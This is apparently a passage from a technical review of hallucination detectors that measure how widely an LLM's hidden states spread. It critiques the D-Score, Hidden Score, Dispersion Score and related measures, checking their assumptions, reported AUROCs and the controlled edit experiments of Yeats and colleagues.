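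If the conflict appears at only one token, such as a wrong name, its pattern is nonzero only at that token, so S can be perpendicular to it only if the coherent part is zero there. But the proposition describes conflict as something the model holds in addition to the asserted content, so the coherent part should be nonzero at that token. More generally, if no token's coherent vector is a linear combination of the others, the patterns of S span all the available dimensions, and C can be perpendicular to them only if it is zero.

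Without the assumption, the proposition can fail even with two tokens. Suppose the coherent part gives both tokens the vector (10, 0), and the conflict adds (0, 5) to the second. S then has one nonzero singular value, 14.1, and C has one, 5. Their ratio is 2.83, so for τ = 3 the proposition's strength condition is met and the D-Score should rise from 1 to 2. But the singular values of the combined table are 14.6 and 3.4, a ratio of 4.27, so the D-Score stays at 1. Part of the conflict has strengthened the leading direction. To produce the predicted singular value of 5, the conflict would have to appear on both tokens with opposite signs, which means it would already be present on the first token, before the model had reached the error.

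Longer texts soften this problem, because a single token makes up only a small part of a pattern that runs through the whole text. They also make the strength condition harder to meet. If the coherent vectors have an average of length a, then σ₁ is at least a√T for a text of T tokens. A conflict of length c that points the same way at k tokens has a singular value of c√k. To clear the floor it needs

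c/a ≥ √(T/k) / τ

When a conflict covers 4 of 400 tokens and τ = 10, the conflict vector must be at least as long as the average coherent vector. When it covers a single token, the vector must be at least twice that length. Raimondi and colleagues describe the extra traces as signals that need not dominate the representation, but when few tokens are affected, the condition requires the traces to be large at those tokens. Errors that run through a whole passage would meet the condition more easily.

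Conflict could even lower the D-Score. If S has singular values of 10, 4 and 4 and τ is 3, the floor is 3.33, which all three values exceed, so the score is 3. If a conflict along the leading direction raises the largest value to 13, the floor rises to 4.33 and the score falls to 1. Raimondi and colleagues accept that their hypothesis can fail when the change is mainly in magnitude.

They call the orthogonality assumption idealised and say that in practice the separation may hold only statistically. For the statistical argument in their appendix, they assume that most correct texts have a D-Score of at most a and most hallucinated texts have a D-Score of at least b, with b greater than a. A threshold between a and b then misclassifies few texts. The same argument applies to any score that separates the two groups, and it doesn't explain why the D-Score should separate them.

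Even if the assumptions hold, the proof does not require C to be a conflict. C could equally be a second topic, a quotation or a change of style halfway through the text, provided that it was strong enough and occupied its own directions. Raimondi and colleagues concede this for long or complex texts. They recommend reporting results separately by length to find out whether the score partly reflects differences in length and complexity within a dataset, but they have not yet done so.

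The conflict account could also explain a high Hidden Score, since a vector that gains a component in a new direction lies further from the span of the others. But one conflict direction multiplies the determinant by a single factor, however many tokens have a component in it, and the Hidden Score divides the logarithm of that factor by the number of tokens, m. If the factor is 11 and the text has 100 tokens, the score rises by only 0.024.

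### Results on FAVA-Annotation

The main test for both scores is FAVA-Annotation, a set of passages written by language models in which human annotators marked the errors. Sriramanan and colleagues use 167 passages with errors and 167 without, and the percentages reported by Raimondi and colleagues are consistent with the same counts. Both groups choose the best layer for each model on the same data they use for evaluation. The table gives AUROCs. The attention score in the last column, also from Sriramanan and colleagues, is the average logarithm of the attention weight from each token to itself.

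| Model | Perplexity | Hidden Score | D-Score | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53.2 | 58.4 | 62.9 | 72.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 53.2 | 57.1 | 67.0 | 68.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | 54.0 | 58.2 | 63.9 | 71.7 |

The D-Score beats the Hidden Score on all three models, by between 4.4 and 9.9 points. Raimondi and colleagues correctly describe it as the best of the methods they list, but their list leaves out the attention score, which does better on every model. On the same data, EigenScore reached 59.0 when Sriramanan and colleagues used 20 GPT-3 answers per prompt and Llama-2-7B processed the answers. The Hidden Score did about as well from one text.

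None of these spread scores would make a good detector on its own. If we allow false alarms on 5 per cent of the correct passages, the D-Score catches 13 to 18 per cent of the hallucinated ones and the Hidden Score catches 10 to 12 per cent.

The Hidden Score's advantage over chance is also uncertain. With 167 passages in each class, an AUROC near 60 has a standard error of about three points. A score with no signal, tried at 32 independent layers, would reach about 56.5 at its best layer. A model's layers are far from independent, so the real effect of choosing the best one must be smaller, and Sriramanan and colleagues report that the Hidden Score is very stable from layer to layer. But 57.1 and 58.4 are so close to 50 that even a modest effect could account for much of the advantage. The D-Score's figures are further from chance, and Raimondi and colleagues show for Llama-3-8B that a broad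 range of layers and values of τ gives similar results, though on the same dataset.

Some of the comparison figures look wrong. For perplexity and two entropy measures, Sriramanan and colleagues report the same AUROC, accuracy and detection rate for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to two decimal places. Only the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, differ. Two models with different training and vocabularies are unlikely to match on all nine numbers, so a copying error seems most likely. Raimondi and colleagues' table has the same matching rows. At least one model's baselines are therefore unreliable, which matters most for Llama-3-8B, where the D-Score appears to have its largest lead.

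Sriramanan and colleagues also break the results down by type of error, with equal numbers of positive and negative passages for each type.

| Type of error | Passages | Hidden Score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 120 | 80.5 | 69.0 |
| Entity | 374 | 67.9 | 60.1 |
| Unverifiable | 174 | 63.3 | 49.3 |
| Relation | 50 | 58.7 | 58.1 |
| Subjective | 182 | 56.3 | 48.4 |

The Hidden Score is much better at finding invented statements than at finding errors in general. If it detected conflict with stored knowledge, we would expect a different order. A model is most likely to hold counter-evidence when a passage gives the wrong entity or relation for something real, and least likely when the passage describes something that does not exist. Raimondi and colleagues include missing support among their conflict signals, which could cover inventions, but invented names are also unfamiliar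 text, and that could explain the result too. The relation figure comes from only 50 passages and has a standard error of about eight points. The entity set has 374 passages, more than the whole balanced set of 334, so the two analyses must use different negative passages, and we can't compare the figures for each error type directly with the overall 58.4.

On RAGTruth, where annotators checked summaries against their source documents, the D-Score reached 57.3 on Llama-2-7B, 61.5 on Llama-3-8B and 60.2 on Vicuna-7B, compared with 54.1, 55.0 and 51.9 for the Hidden Score. Raimondi and colleagues claim an improvement on every measure for every model, but at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate on Llama-3-8B, the Hidden Score detected 15.8 per cent of the hallucinated summaries and the D-Score detected 12.9 per cent.

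### Errors the model recognises

If the conflict account is right and the score responds to a clash with what the model has learned, the score should work better on errors that the model can recognise. This does not obviously follow from a purely textual account. Raimondi and colleagues tested the prediction by giving each model the prompt and response from FAVA-Annotation and asking it to say, true or false, whether the response was a hallucination. They then removed the hallucinated passages that the model had failed to flag and recomputed the AUROC.

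| Model | Passages left | D-Score, all passages | D-Score, recognised errors | Hidden Score, all passages | Hidden Score, recognised errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 256 | 62.9 | 62.8 | 58.4 | 56.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 118 | 67.0 | 72.5 | 57.1 | 62.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | 134 | 63.9 | 65.5 | 58.2 | 59.6 |

The prediction holds on Llama-3-8B, barely on Vicuna-7B and not at all on Llama-2-7B. Raimondi and colleagues emphasise the 72.5 and conclude that much of the D-Score's error on the full dataset comes from models failing to recognise false claims. A clear gain on one model out of three is weak support for that, especially since that model has the fewest passages, 118. The full set has 167 correct passages, so the filtering must have removed some of those too, perhaps to keep the classes equal. If so, the result is based on 59 recognised errors, and its standard error is close to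 five points, about the size of the gain.

The Hidden Score improved by 5.1 points on the same Llama-3-8B passages, almost as much as the D-Score's 5.5, so the gain can't come from the D-Score's way of counting directions. Both scores may be detecting a real conflict signal, or the errors that Llama-3-8B flags may be the more blatant ones, in passages that also differ from correct text in other ways. A fairer test would compare flagged and unflagged errors in passages of similar length, topic and wording.

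The test also depends on the model's stated verdict, which may differ from the internal belief the theory concerns. A model could hold counter-evidence and still answer "false", or answer "true" because a passage sounds careless. In a companion test, Raimondi and colleagues removed the correct passages that the model had wrongly flagged. The D-Score moved from 62.9 to 61.9 on Llama-2-7B, from 67.0 to 67.1 on Llama-3-8B and from 63.9 to 63.2 on Vicuna-7B.

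## Do hallucinated answers spread more, or less?

The Hidden Score and the D-Score both treat wide spread among a text's tokens as evidence against the text, while other researchers treat it as evidence in the text's favour. If spread measured a model's uncertainty, it should either rise or fall as uncertainty grows, and the theory should at least predict which.

### Predictions that errors spread more

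Scores that compare sampled answers, such as EigenScore and effective rank, should be higher for hallucinated answers, according to the self-consistency argument. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), a study of compressed models, also treats a higher EigenScore as evidence of hallucination.

Raimondi and colleagues make a different argument for a single text, based on conflict with what the model has learned. They argue that a well-supported text, by contrast, organises its entities, relations and grammar around one coherent interpretation, which keeps the hidden states close to a few dominant directions. They predict which way the score should move before reporting results, although they use labelled examples to choose the layer and the tolerance τ. The formula in their introduction mistakenly reverses the score. It counts the singular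 values outside a factor τ of the largest, while the formal definition counts those within it. The two counts add up to the number of non-zero singular values, so one falls as the other rises.

Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, predict the same direction for a different quantity. They represent each answer by the hidden state of its last token at one layer, and find its nearest neighbours among the answers to other questions in the same dataset. If Qⱼ is the distance to the j-th nearest of T neighbours, the local intrinsic dimension is

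m = [ (1/(T − 1)) Σ log(Q_T / Qⱼ) ]⁻¹

where j runs from 1 to T − 1. In a space of m dimensions, the number of points within a radius r grows as r to the power m, so when m is large most neighbours lie close to the outer edge. Three neighbours at distances of 0.5, 0.8 and 1 give a dimension of 2.2, while distances of 0.9, 0.95 and 1 give 12.8.

Yin and colleagues expect truthful answers to have lower dimensions because they resemble natural language, which is highly structured. They argue that an untruthful continuation mixes the human distribution of the prompt with the model's own more complex one. But truthful answers are also the model's continuations of a human prompt, so mixing alone can't distinguish them from untruthful ones. Yin and colleagues must also assume that the model writes more like a person when it is right. In support, they show that human answers have lower dimensions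 than untruthful model outputs at every position, but this comparison can't separate the effect of truthfulness from the effect of who wrote the answer.

In their tests, wrong answers nevertheless tended to have a higher intrinsic dimension than correct ones, as predicted. The tests used 500 neighbours from sets of 2,000 answers, with two Llama-2 models and four question-answering datasets. Without example questions in the prompt, a corrected version of the estimator had an average AUROC of 74.6 on the 7B model and 76.4 on the 13B model, compared with 69.4 and 73.6 for semantic entropy. But they also found that instruction tuning tends to raise the intrinsic dimension, and that across stages of training a higher dimension correlates with better generalisation.

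### Predictions that errors spread less

Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *D2HScore*, start from the opposite picture of a good answer. Each token of a faithful response, they argue, should contribute something of its own, so the hidden states should be varied. They expect a hallucinated response to have overly uniform states, which they call semantic collapse. Their Dispersion Score for a layer is the average distance of the answer's T token vectors hₜ from their centre c:

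D = (1/T) Σ ‖hₜ − c‖

The final score averages D over all layers, and a low value marks a hallucination.

They chose this direction after looking at data. Before defining the score, they plot token vectors from layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B for faithful and hallucinated answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The faithful tokens are widely scattered and the hallucinated ones form tight clusters. The Dispersion Score reaches an AUROC of 74 on GSM8K, but this is weak confirmation because the same dataset was used to choose the direction.

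But the direction did carry over to other models. In a separate comparison, apparently on the reading-comprehension test Belebele, the Dispersion Score reached 64.3 on Llama-2-7B, 58.3 on Qwen1.5-7B, 76.6 on Llama-3.1-8B and 96.1 on a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The last figure is so high that it may reflect something cruder than factual doubt. Ding and colleagues cut responses off at 1,024 tokens and label them by exact match with the reference. A reasoning model that ran out of space before stating its answer would therefore be labelled as hallucinating, and a detector could score well by recognising unfinished text.

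Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, also treat a low score as a sign of hallucination, using almost the same formula as the Hidden Score. They build questions from internet protocol specifications and test detectors on a 14-billion-parameter model that writes out long chains of reasoning. For each question and answer, they compute the centred covariance of the hidden states at every layer and average the logarithms of its singular values. They say high values indicate "more complete, structured, and reliable internal representations".

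Sriramanan and colleagues, whose procedure the audit follows, associate a larger volume with hallucination. Centring can't explain the disagreement, because they found it made no noticeable difference. The audit is also inconsistent. Its results table describes the method's idea as sparse spectral patterns implying factual coherence, which suggests that a spectrum concentrated in a few directions, and so a low score, should indicate a correct text.

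The results support neither reading. The AUROC was 50.1, with a reported variation of 4.8 points. Accuracy was 61.6 per cent and recall 91.8 per cent. Together with the reported F1 score, these figures fit a balanced test set where the threshold flags about 92 per cent of hallucinated texts and 69 per cent of correct ones. The AUROC should then be above 50, unless the ranking is worse than chance elsewhere in the range. That would happen if hallucinated texts had middling scores and correct texts had very high or very low ones, in which case neither high nor low scores would reliably indicate hallucination. The figures could also come from different layers or runs.

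The audit suggests why long reasoning might reverse the usual pattern. In some hallucinated chains, the model keeps returning to the same false claim and trying to correct it, which lowers the diversity of meaning. Lu and colleagues report that semantic entropy is lower for these chains than for correct ones. These chains are exceptions, since semantic entropy still had an AUROC of 85.2 in its usual direction. That figure may overstate how well consistency methods work, because the dataset keeps only examples that passed agreement checks across several generations.

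### Noise and outliers

Random matrix theory studies the eigenvalues of large matrices with random entries. It offers a baseline for what a spectrum looks like when it contains no structure at all. Ettori (2026), in *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning*, a master's thesis, uses that baseline to explain a hallucination detector first described in *EigenTrack* (2025). Suppose we have N vectors of d coordinates, and every coordinate is independent noise with variance σ². For large N and d, the non-zero eigenvalues of their covariance matrix lie between

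σ²(1 − √q)² and σ²(1 + √q)², where q = d/N

The detector joins the hidden states of several layers into one long vector per token and keeps a window of the most recent tokens. With eight layers of 4,096 coordinates and a window of 64 tokens, q would be 512, and noise eigenvalues would run from 468σ² to 558σ². This range is narrow, so the 64 directions matter almost equally.

Ettori first predicts that hallucination moves the spectrum towards this noise pattern, because the model's representations lose their structure. He calls this a collapse, but his vectors spread evenly over all available directions, whereas Ding and colleagues use the word for vectors that crowd together around a point.

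Later in the same chapter, he predicts that hallucination-inducing contexts produce strong, correlated components along a few directions, which appear as outlier eigenvalues well above the noise band. But he also treats such outliers as a sign of meaningful content and their disappearance as a sign of failure. Either a flatter spectrum or a more concentrated one could therefore count as confirming his account.

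His plots seem to show both effects. Hallucinated sequences have a larger sum of the five leading eigenvalues, which he interprets as variance concentrating in a few directions, but they also have higher spectral entropy and lie closer to the noise pattern. Both can be true because a larger sum can be a smaller share of the total. If a factual sequence has one eigenvalue of 50 and nineteen of 1, its top five add up to 54, or 78 per cent of the total. A hallucinated sequence with twenty eigenvalues of 15 has a larger top-five sum, 75, because its total variance is larger, but that sum is only 25 per cent of the total.

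The detector can work whichever prediction is right, because it feeds 22 spectral features into a small recurrent network that learns from labelled examples how they relate to hallucination. Its AUROCs on three Llama models run from 84.2 to 89.4. However, Ettori induces hallucinations by pairing a passage with an unrelated question, while the factual cases use the question that belongs to the passage, so the classifier could score well by recognising the mismatch rather than detecting errors. The features are also evidently sensitive to subject matter. When he trains the same kind of classifier to separate general web questions from questions about European law, its AUROCs on the same models are higher, from 85.5 to 92.4.

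### Movement between layers

Another way to measure spread is to follow one token through the network's layers. The spike that Srey and colleagues found at a wrong word suggests that more variation across layers means more uncertainty. However, they let a classifier learn the direction of this relationship, partly because they found fixed rules about layers unreliable.

Their main example is Chain-of-Embedding, a score from Wang and colleagues (2024) that measures the size and angle of the steps between successive layers. Its designers had observed that correct answers took larger steps and turned through smaller angles. One version of it, CoE-R, gave these AUROCs in Srey and colleagues' experiments:

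| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 53.5 | 37.8 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 65.4 | 32.3 |
| MGSM (multilingual mathematics) | 54.8 | 66.1 |

On SciQ, the score ranks answers in roughly the right order for the smaller model but in the wrong order for the larger one, Llama-3.1-8B. Reversing the score for the larger model would give 67.7 on SciQ but only 33.9 on MGSM. A logistic regression trained on the correctness labels did consistently better with the same two features, so the features contain information about errors that a fixed rule misses.

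Ding and colleagues compute a Drift Score by averaging the hidden representations of the tokens that the final token attends to most, then measuring how far this average moves from one layer to the next. They always interpret large movements as progressive reasoning and small ones as a warning of hallucination. The score reaches 76 on GSM8K and does better than chance on all four models in the Belebele comparison. Srey and colleagues have the opposite intuition about movement, but they measure variance for individual tokens, so both intuitions could hold.

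### When opposite signs are compatible

The scores differ in enough respects that some of the apparent contradictions disappear.

| Score | Vectors compared | Average vector removed | Depends on overall scale | Layer | A high value marks | Basis for the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | Sampled answers to one question | No | No | Middle | Error | Self-consistency argument |
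| Hidden Score | Tokens of prompt and answer | No | Yes | Best for each model | Error | Experiments |
| D-Score | Tokens of one text | No | No | Best for each model | Error | Stated hypothesis |
| Dispersion Score | Tokens of the answer | Yes | Yes | Average of all | Faithfulness | Plotted examples |
| Audit's hidden-state score | Tokens of question and answer | Yes | Yes | Best on validation data | Reliability | Stated interpretation |
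| Local intrinsic dimension | Answers to different questions | Not applicable | No | One after the layer where dimension peaks | Error | Stated hypothesis |
| Random-matrix features | Recent tokens, several layers joined | No | Some do | Every third or fourth | Either | Trained classifier |
| Variance across layers | One token at every layer | Yes | Log-determinant only | All | Either | Trained classifier |

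EigenScore and the Dispersion Score do not conflict. A model that knows how to solve a problem could produce ten solutions that agree, each with varied steps, so spread would be low across the answers and high within each one. Local intrinsic dimension describes where an answer lies among the answers to other questions, so it measures neither kind of spread.

Even when spread is measured across the tokens within each text, different formulas can rank two texts in opposite orders. Suppose each text has six tokens, which lie in opposite pairs along three perpendicular axes, so their average is zero. In text A, the tokens in the three pairs are 10, 1 and 1 from the centre. In text B, all six tokens are 3 from the centre.

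| | Average distance from centre | Sum of log eigenvalues (non-zero only) | D-Score, τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 4 | 6.68 | 1 |
| Text B | 3 | 8.67 | 3 |

The Dispersion Score is higher for A because of the two distant tokens. The log-determinant and the D-Score are higher for B, whose variation is more balanced. If A were faithful and B hallucinated, every score, interpreted as its designers intended, would correctly identify B as the hallucinated answer.

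Centring can have a similar effect. Suppose we add the same vector of length 5, at right angles to the three axes, to every token of text B. The average distance from the centre is still 3, but the shared vector adds a fourth direction, so the D-Score rises to 4. If the shared vector has length 10 instead, the D-Score falls to 1, because the other directions are no longer within a factor of 5 of the shared one. A vector shared by all the tokens can therefore change the D-Score without affecting the Dispersion Score.

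Differences in answer length are another possible source of opposite results. With T independent vectors, the average squared distance from their mean is 1 − 1/T of the true variance, which is half for two tokens and 95 per cent for twenty. Very short answers therefore tend to have low Dispersion Scores regardless of content. The D-Score can also reach higher values in longer texts. If wrong answers were shorter than right ones in one dataset and longer in another, length alone could link wrong answers to low spread in the first and high spread in the second. The direction of the length difference can also depend on which part of the response is measured. In the audit, the wrong responses for one type of hallucination have longer reasoning than the correct ones (1,409 tokens on average against 1,029) but much shorter final answers (211 against 621).

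The type of task may matter for the same reason. Ding and colleagues test mathematics, theorem problems, multiple-choice knowledge and reading comprehension, while the main tests of the D-Score use passages of factual prose and summaries. In mathematics, a full solution may contain more distinct steps than a failed attempt that repeats itself. In factual prose, an invented detail may add unfamiliar content to an otherwise uniform passage. But the contrast between long reasoning and short factual answers can't fully explain the difference, because the Dispersion Score keeps its direction on reading comprehension.

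### The disagreement that remains

Ding and colleagues expect the tokens of a faithful text to be varied, while Raimondi and colleagues expect them to follow a few dominant directions. Both claims are about the same object, so the difference in formulas doesn't reconcile them. Raimondi and colleagues make an exception for complex texts, which could account for the results on mathematics, but only if we could tell in advance which texts were complex enough to reverse the score.

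*D2HScore* compares its method with seven others, but not with the Hidden Score or the D-Score, so its results can't be used to compare the three scores on the same text. Running all three on both the mathematics solutions and the factual passages, with the same model and answers matched for length, would show whether the formulas or the data cause the reversal. The audit's disagreement with Sriramanan and colleagues doesn't need this test yet, because an AUROC of 50 is chance level, so there is no effect to explain.

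### Choosing the sign from the results

Semantic entropy has the same interpretation on every dataset, even where it predicts errors badly. If wide spread predicts errors on one dataset and narrow spread predicts them on another, then on at least one of those datasets, either wide spread doesn't go with indecision or indecision doesn't go with error.

An independent measure of uncertainty can help to tell whether a reversal comes from how the score relates to uncertainty or from how uncertainty relates to errors. On SciQ with Llama-3.1-8B, where CoE-R was reversed, perplexity reached 78.6 and semantic entropy 79.0 in their usual directions. Uncertain answers were still more likely to be wrong, so the reversal came from how CoE-R relates to uncertainty. On Belebele with Llama-2-7B, perplexity reached only 44.4 and token entropy 43.5, while Ding and colleagues' combined score reached 72.2.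 Token-level uncertainty was slightly higher for correct answers there, so it probably doesn't explain why the combined score worked.

Choosing a score's direction after seeing the labels also raises the reported AUROC, because a result of 45 can be reversed to 55. The gain is small for a large dataset but adds to the gain from choosing a layer. For a score with no signal on the 334 passages of FAVA-Annotation, choosing the best of 32 independent layers would give an AUROC of about 56.5, and also choosing the direction at each layer would raise it to about 57.4.

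If a detector needs labelled errors from each new dataset to determine whether high or low scores indicate hallucination, it no longer works without labels. Nor can its users choose one direction for a mixture of questions. If the AUROC is 70 on one half of the questions and 30 on the other, comparisons within the two halves average 50. Comparisons between answers from different halves depend on which kind of question has higher scores overall, which may reflect topic more than uncertainty.

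A trained classifier can learn whether hallucinated answers spread more or less, but what it learns may hold only for its training data. Srey and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on others. With their three internal features, average AUROC fell by 12.2 points to 60.6. With the full hidden states, it fell by 21.7 points to 49.4, which is no better than guessing. The internal features transferred better, but one of them is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which measures uncertainty directly. The result therefore doesn't establish that the direction of the difference in spread carries over to new datasets.

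## What moves the scores when one property of an answer is changed?

A score could behave differently on two datasets because the texts differ in length, wording or difficulty. In a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2025, Yeats and colleagues removed most of this ambiguity by writing the texts themselves. They filled a template with correct answers, changed one property at a time, and fed every version through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by teacher forcing.

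### The template and the edits

Each prompt asks a question with one numerical answer. The response quotes the question and then gives the number, as in "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." The 550 questions cover three subjects. The 400 multiplication questions use factors between 40 and 59, the 70 history questions ask for the year of a famous event, and the 80 counting questions ask how often a word appears in a list that repeats it 3 to 12 times. A pooled set combines 75 multiplication questions with all the history and counting questions.

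Yeats and colleagues made five kinds of edit, each at three levels of severity. These are the most severe versions:

| Edit | What changes |
|---|---|
| Wrong | The number is off by 100 to 999 in multiplication, 21 to 50 years in history, or 3 in counting |
| Hedged | The word "not" appears before the number |
| Irrelevant | The prompt asks a question from another subject, and the response stays the same |
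| Self-contradictory | The response appears four times, with a wrong number in the first three and the right one in the last |
| Truncated | The response stops after 70 per cent of its length |

The hedging edit uses "probably" and "maybe" at its milder levels, but its stronger wording is "not", which is a denial. "The answer is not 2438" is false but expresses no doubt, so the figures for this edit are weak evidence of how hedging affects the scores.

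They computed three scores over the prompt and response together: the Hidden Score, matrix entropy, and the attention score, which reflects how much each token attends to itself. They treated a high value on any of the three as a sign of hallucination. Each AUROC below is the highest across the model's 32 layers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Wrong numbers

The first table gives the results for the largest numerical errors.

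| Subject | Hidden Score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| History | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Counting | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| All three pooled | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The Hidden Score separates right from wrong products well, and nearly as well (0.88) when the wrong product is off by less than 10. In counting, it is close to chance even at its best layer. The pooled figure of 0.57 is surprising because it is well below the average of the three subjects, about 0.71.

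Yeats and colleagues explain the drop with plots of the scores at each layer. Wrong answers in multiplication and history tend to score somewhat higher than correct ones, but scores differ much more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. The subjects' curves run parallel through the network, so choosing another layer doesn't make their scores more similar. A threshold that suits one subject will therefore flag nearly every answer in another or none in a third.

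We can use the sizes of the pooled set to check how complete this effect is. A wrong answer and a correct one picked at random come from different subjects about two-thirds of the time. If the subject alone decides which of those two scores higher, a wrong history answer outscores a correct multiplication answer exactly as often as a correct history answer outscores a wrong multiplication answer, so these comparisons average 0.5. Adding the within-subject comparisons at 0.92, 0.69 and 0.53 gives a pooled AUROC of 0.57, which matches the reported figure. The same calculation gives 0.56 for both smaller sizes of error, which also matches. The calculation is approximate because the best layer differs between subjects, but it suggests that the Hidden Score carries almost no information about correctness across subjects. For the attention score, the calculation gives 0.58 and the reported figure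 is 0.60, which fits the observation by Yeats and colleagues that this score is least affected by the change of subject.

This is unsurprising for a score that averages over tokens, because the right and wrong versions share every token before the number. Changing the subject alters nearly all of the tokens, and the change appears twice because the response quotes the question.

The gap between multiplication (AUROC 0.92) and counting (0.53) probably has a similar cause. Multiplication questions are almost identical in form, so their correct answers should have similar scores, and a small shift is easier to detect. Counting questions contain anywhere from 3 to 12 copies of a word, in both the prompt and the response. Yeats and colleagues find that the Hidden Score and matrix entropy vary much more on counting than on multiplication, and attribute this to the scale of the hidden states. The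 varying number of copies is another likely reason. Under either explanation, the gap need not mean that the model is better at recognising a wrong product than a wrong count, though that could also be true.

### When subject and error rate go together

The pooled set has the same proportion of wrong answers in every subject, so differences between subjects can only add noise to the scores and pull the AUROC towards 0.5. Real question sets are rarely so balanced. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors on small models, reports that the models answered 2.5 per cent of commonsense questions wrongly, compared with 93 per cent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a set designed to provoke common errors.

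A score that depended only on which set a question came from, as in the earlier example of arithmetic and geography, would reach an AUROC of 0.95 on an equal mix of questions from these two sets, or 0.05 if it were higher for the commonsense questions. A strong or reversed result on mixed data can therefore come from the same sensitivity to subject that ruins the result on the balanced set. Reporting AUROC separately for each subject would show whether this had happened.

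### Denied and irrelevant answers

The other edits also move the scores, often by far more than a wrong number does. These are the pooled AUROCs for the most severe versions:

| Edit | Hidden Score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" before the number | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Irrelevant | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Self-contradictory | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Truncated | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

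On multiplication questions alone, inserting "not" gives an AUROC of 0.99 for all three scores, higher than for any wrong product. The questions are so uniform that one extra word stands out. The evidence for milder wording is mixed. In slides for a later talk, Yeats and colleagues call the Hidden Score and the attention score good detectors of under-confidence, but in the paper's appendix they describe all three scores as not strongly correlated with verbal confidence.

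The Hidden Score's 0.94 for irrelevant answers, apparently its best result, may have little to do with relevance. In a normal text the response repeats the prompt's question word for word, so the quoted tokens should lie close to existing vectors and add little volume. In an irrelevant text the prompt asks something else, so the quoted question is new and the volume grows. This reading is supported by the pooled AUROC, which peaks at the first of the 32 layers, after a single round of attention. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, favour a hypothesis that the earliest layers mainly turn raw tokens into basic vectors, and a model is unlikely to have compared a question with its answer by then. A correct response that didn't quote the question might look just as suspicious. This would be easy to test, but Yeats and colleagues did not include such responses.

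### Contradictory and truncated answers

When a text gives four answers to one question, the Hidden Score's AUROC is at most 0.03 at every layer, so it ranks these texts almost entirely in the wrong direction. Matrix entropy ranks them almost perfectly in the intended direction. Truncating answers has the opposite effect, raising the Hidden Score and lowering matrix entropy, with AUROCs of 0.99 and 0.00 respectively on multiplication.

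Yeats and colleagues report this split without deriving it. The following explanation is an inference from the formulas. Near-duplicate tokens add little volume, so they lower the Hidden Score. A text of m tokens has at most m non-zero eigenvalues, so its matrix entropy can't exceed log m, a limit that rises with length.

A simplified example shows both effects. Suppose a question has ten tokens whose vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The response quotes the question, and each quoted token has a cosine of 0.9 with its original. The contradictory version contains the response four times, with a cosine of 0.9 between any two copies of the same token. The truncated version omits the last three quoted tokens.

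| Text | Tokens | Hidden Score | Matrix entropy | Limit on matrix entropy (log m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 20 | −0.83 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| Response given four times | 50 | −1.54 | 2.69 | 3.91 |
| Truncated | 17 | −0.68 | 2.43 | 2.83 |

For both edits, both scores move in the same direction in the example as in the experiment. The sizes of the changes in the example are not meaningful, because it omits the answers and the marker that ends the text. The example also assumes that the tokens lost when a text is truncated add less than average. This is plausible because, near the end of a text, many earlier vectors can help account for each new one.

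A higher limit does not by itself raise matrix entropy. Exact copies would leave entropy unchanged because they add no new directions. It rises in the example because the copies differ slightly. Skean and colleagues measured matrix entropy across the tokens of single prompts in Pythia 410M, a small open model, and their results fit this account. Entropy grew as prompts made of random tokens got longer. When they replaced some of a prompt's tokens with repeats and kept its length fixed, entropy in the middle layers fell. The likely reason for the 1.00 is therefore the extra tokens in the contradictory texts rather than the repetition itself. If so, counting tokens would have identified most of these texts too.

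Length probably also explains why the attention score falls when the response appears four times and rises when it stops early. A token's attention weights sum to one, so each token tends to put less weight on itself in a longer text.

The contradictory texts are hard to square with the idea that spread reveals indecision. A response that gives four different products for the same multiplication is clearly undecided, yet the contradictions lower its Hidden Score. If the model gave those four numbers in separate samples, EigenScore would rise. The model did not write these texts, so it was arguably never undecided about them, but the same applies to the wrong products on which the Hidden Score does well. Yeats and colleagues note that a detector that flags high Hidden Scores as errors will therefore miss incoherent answers.

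### Comparing an answer with its neighbours

Since the subject shifts the right and wrong versions of an answer together, Yeats and colleagues propose to measure each answer against altered copies of itself, a step they call perturbation normalisation. It has three parts. First, find the tokens that contain the answer. Next, make k copies of the text with a different answer in each. In their experiments k is 6, and the copies add −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the stated number. Finally, compute the score f for the original and for every copy, and standardise:

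f* = (f(original) − μ) / s

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of f over the six copies.

Suppose, for illustration, that the Hidden Score for "What is 4 × 3?" is 4.00 when the text gives 12 and between 4.08 and 4.16 when it gives any other number. For the text that gives 12, the six copies might average 4.12 with a standard deviation of 0.026, so f* is −4.6. For a text that gives 11 and scores 4.12, one of the six copies gives 12, so the copies might average 4.10 with a standard deviation of 0.052, and f* is 0.4. Both values of f* would stay the same if a change of subject added 1 to every score. f* should therefore be clearly negative for a correct answer and near or above zero for a wrong one.

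On the pooled set, with the smallest numerical errors, this works very well.

| Score | Raw AUROC | Normalised AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Score | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Attention score | 0.55 | 0.89 |

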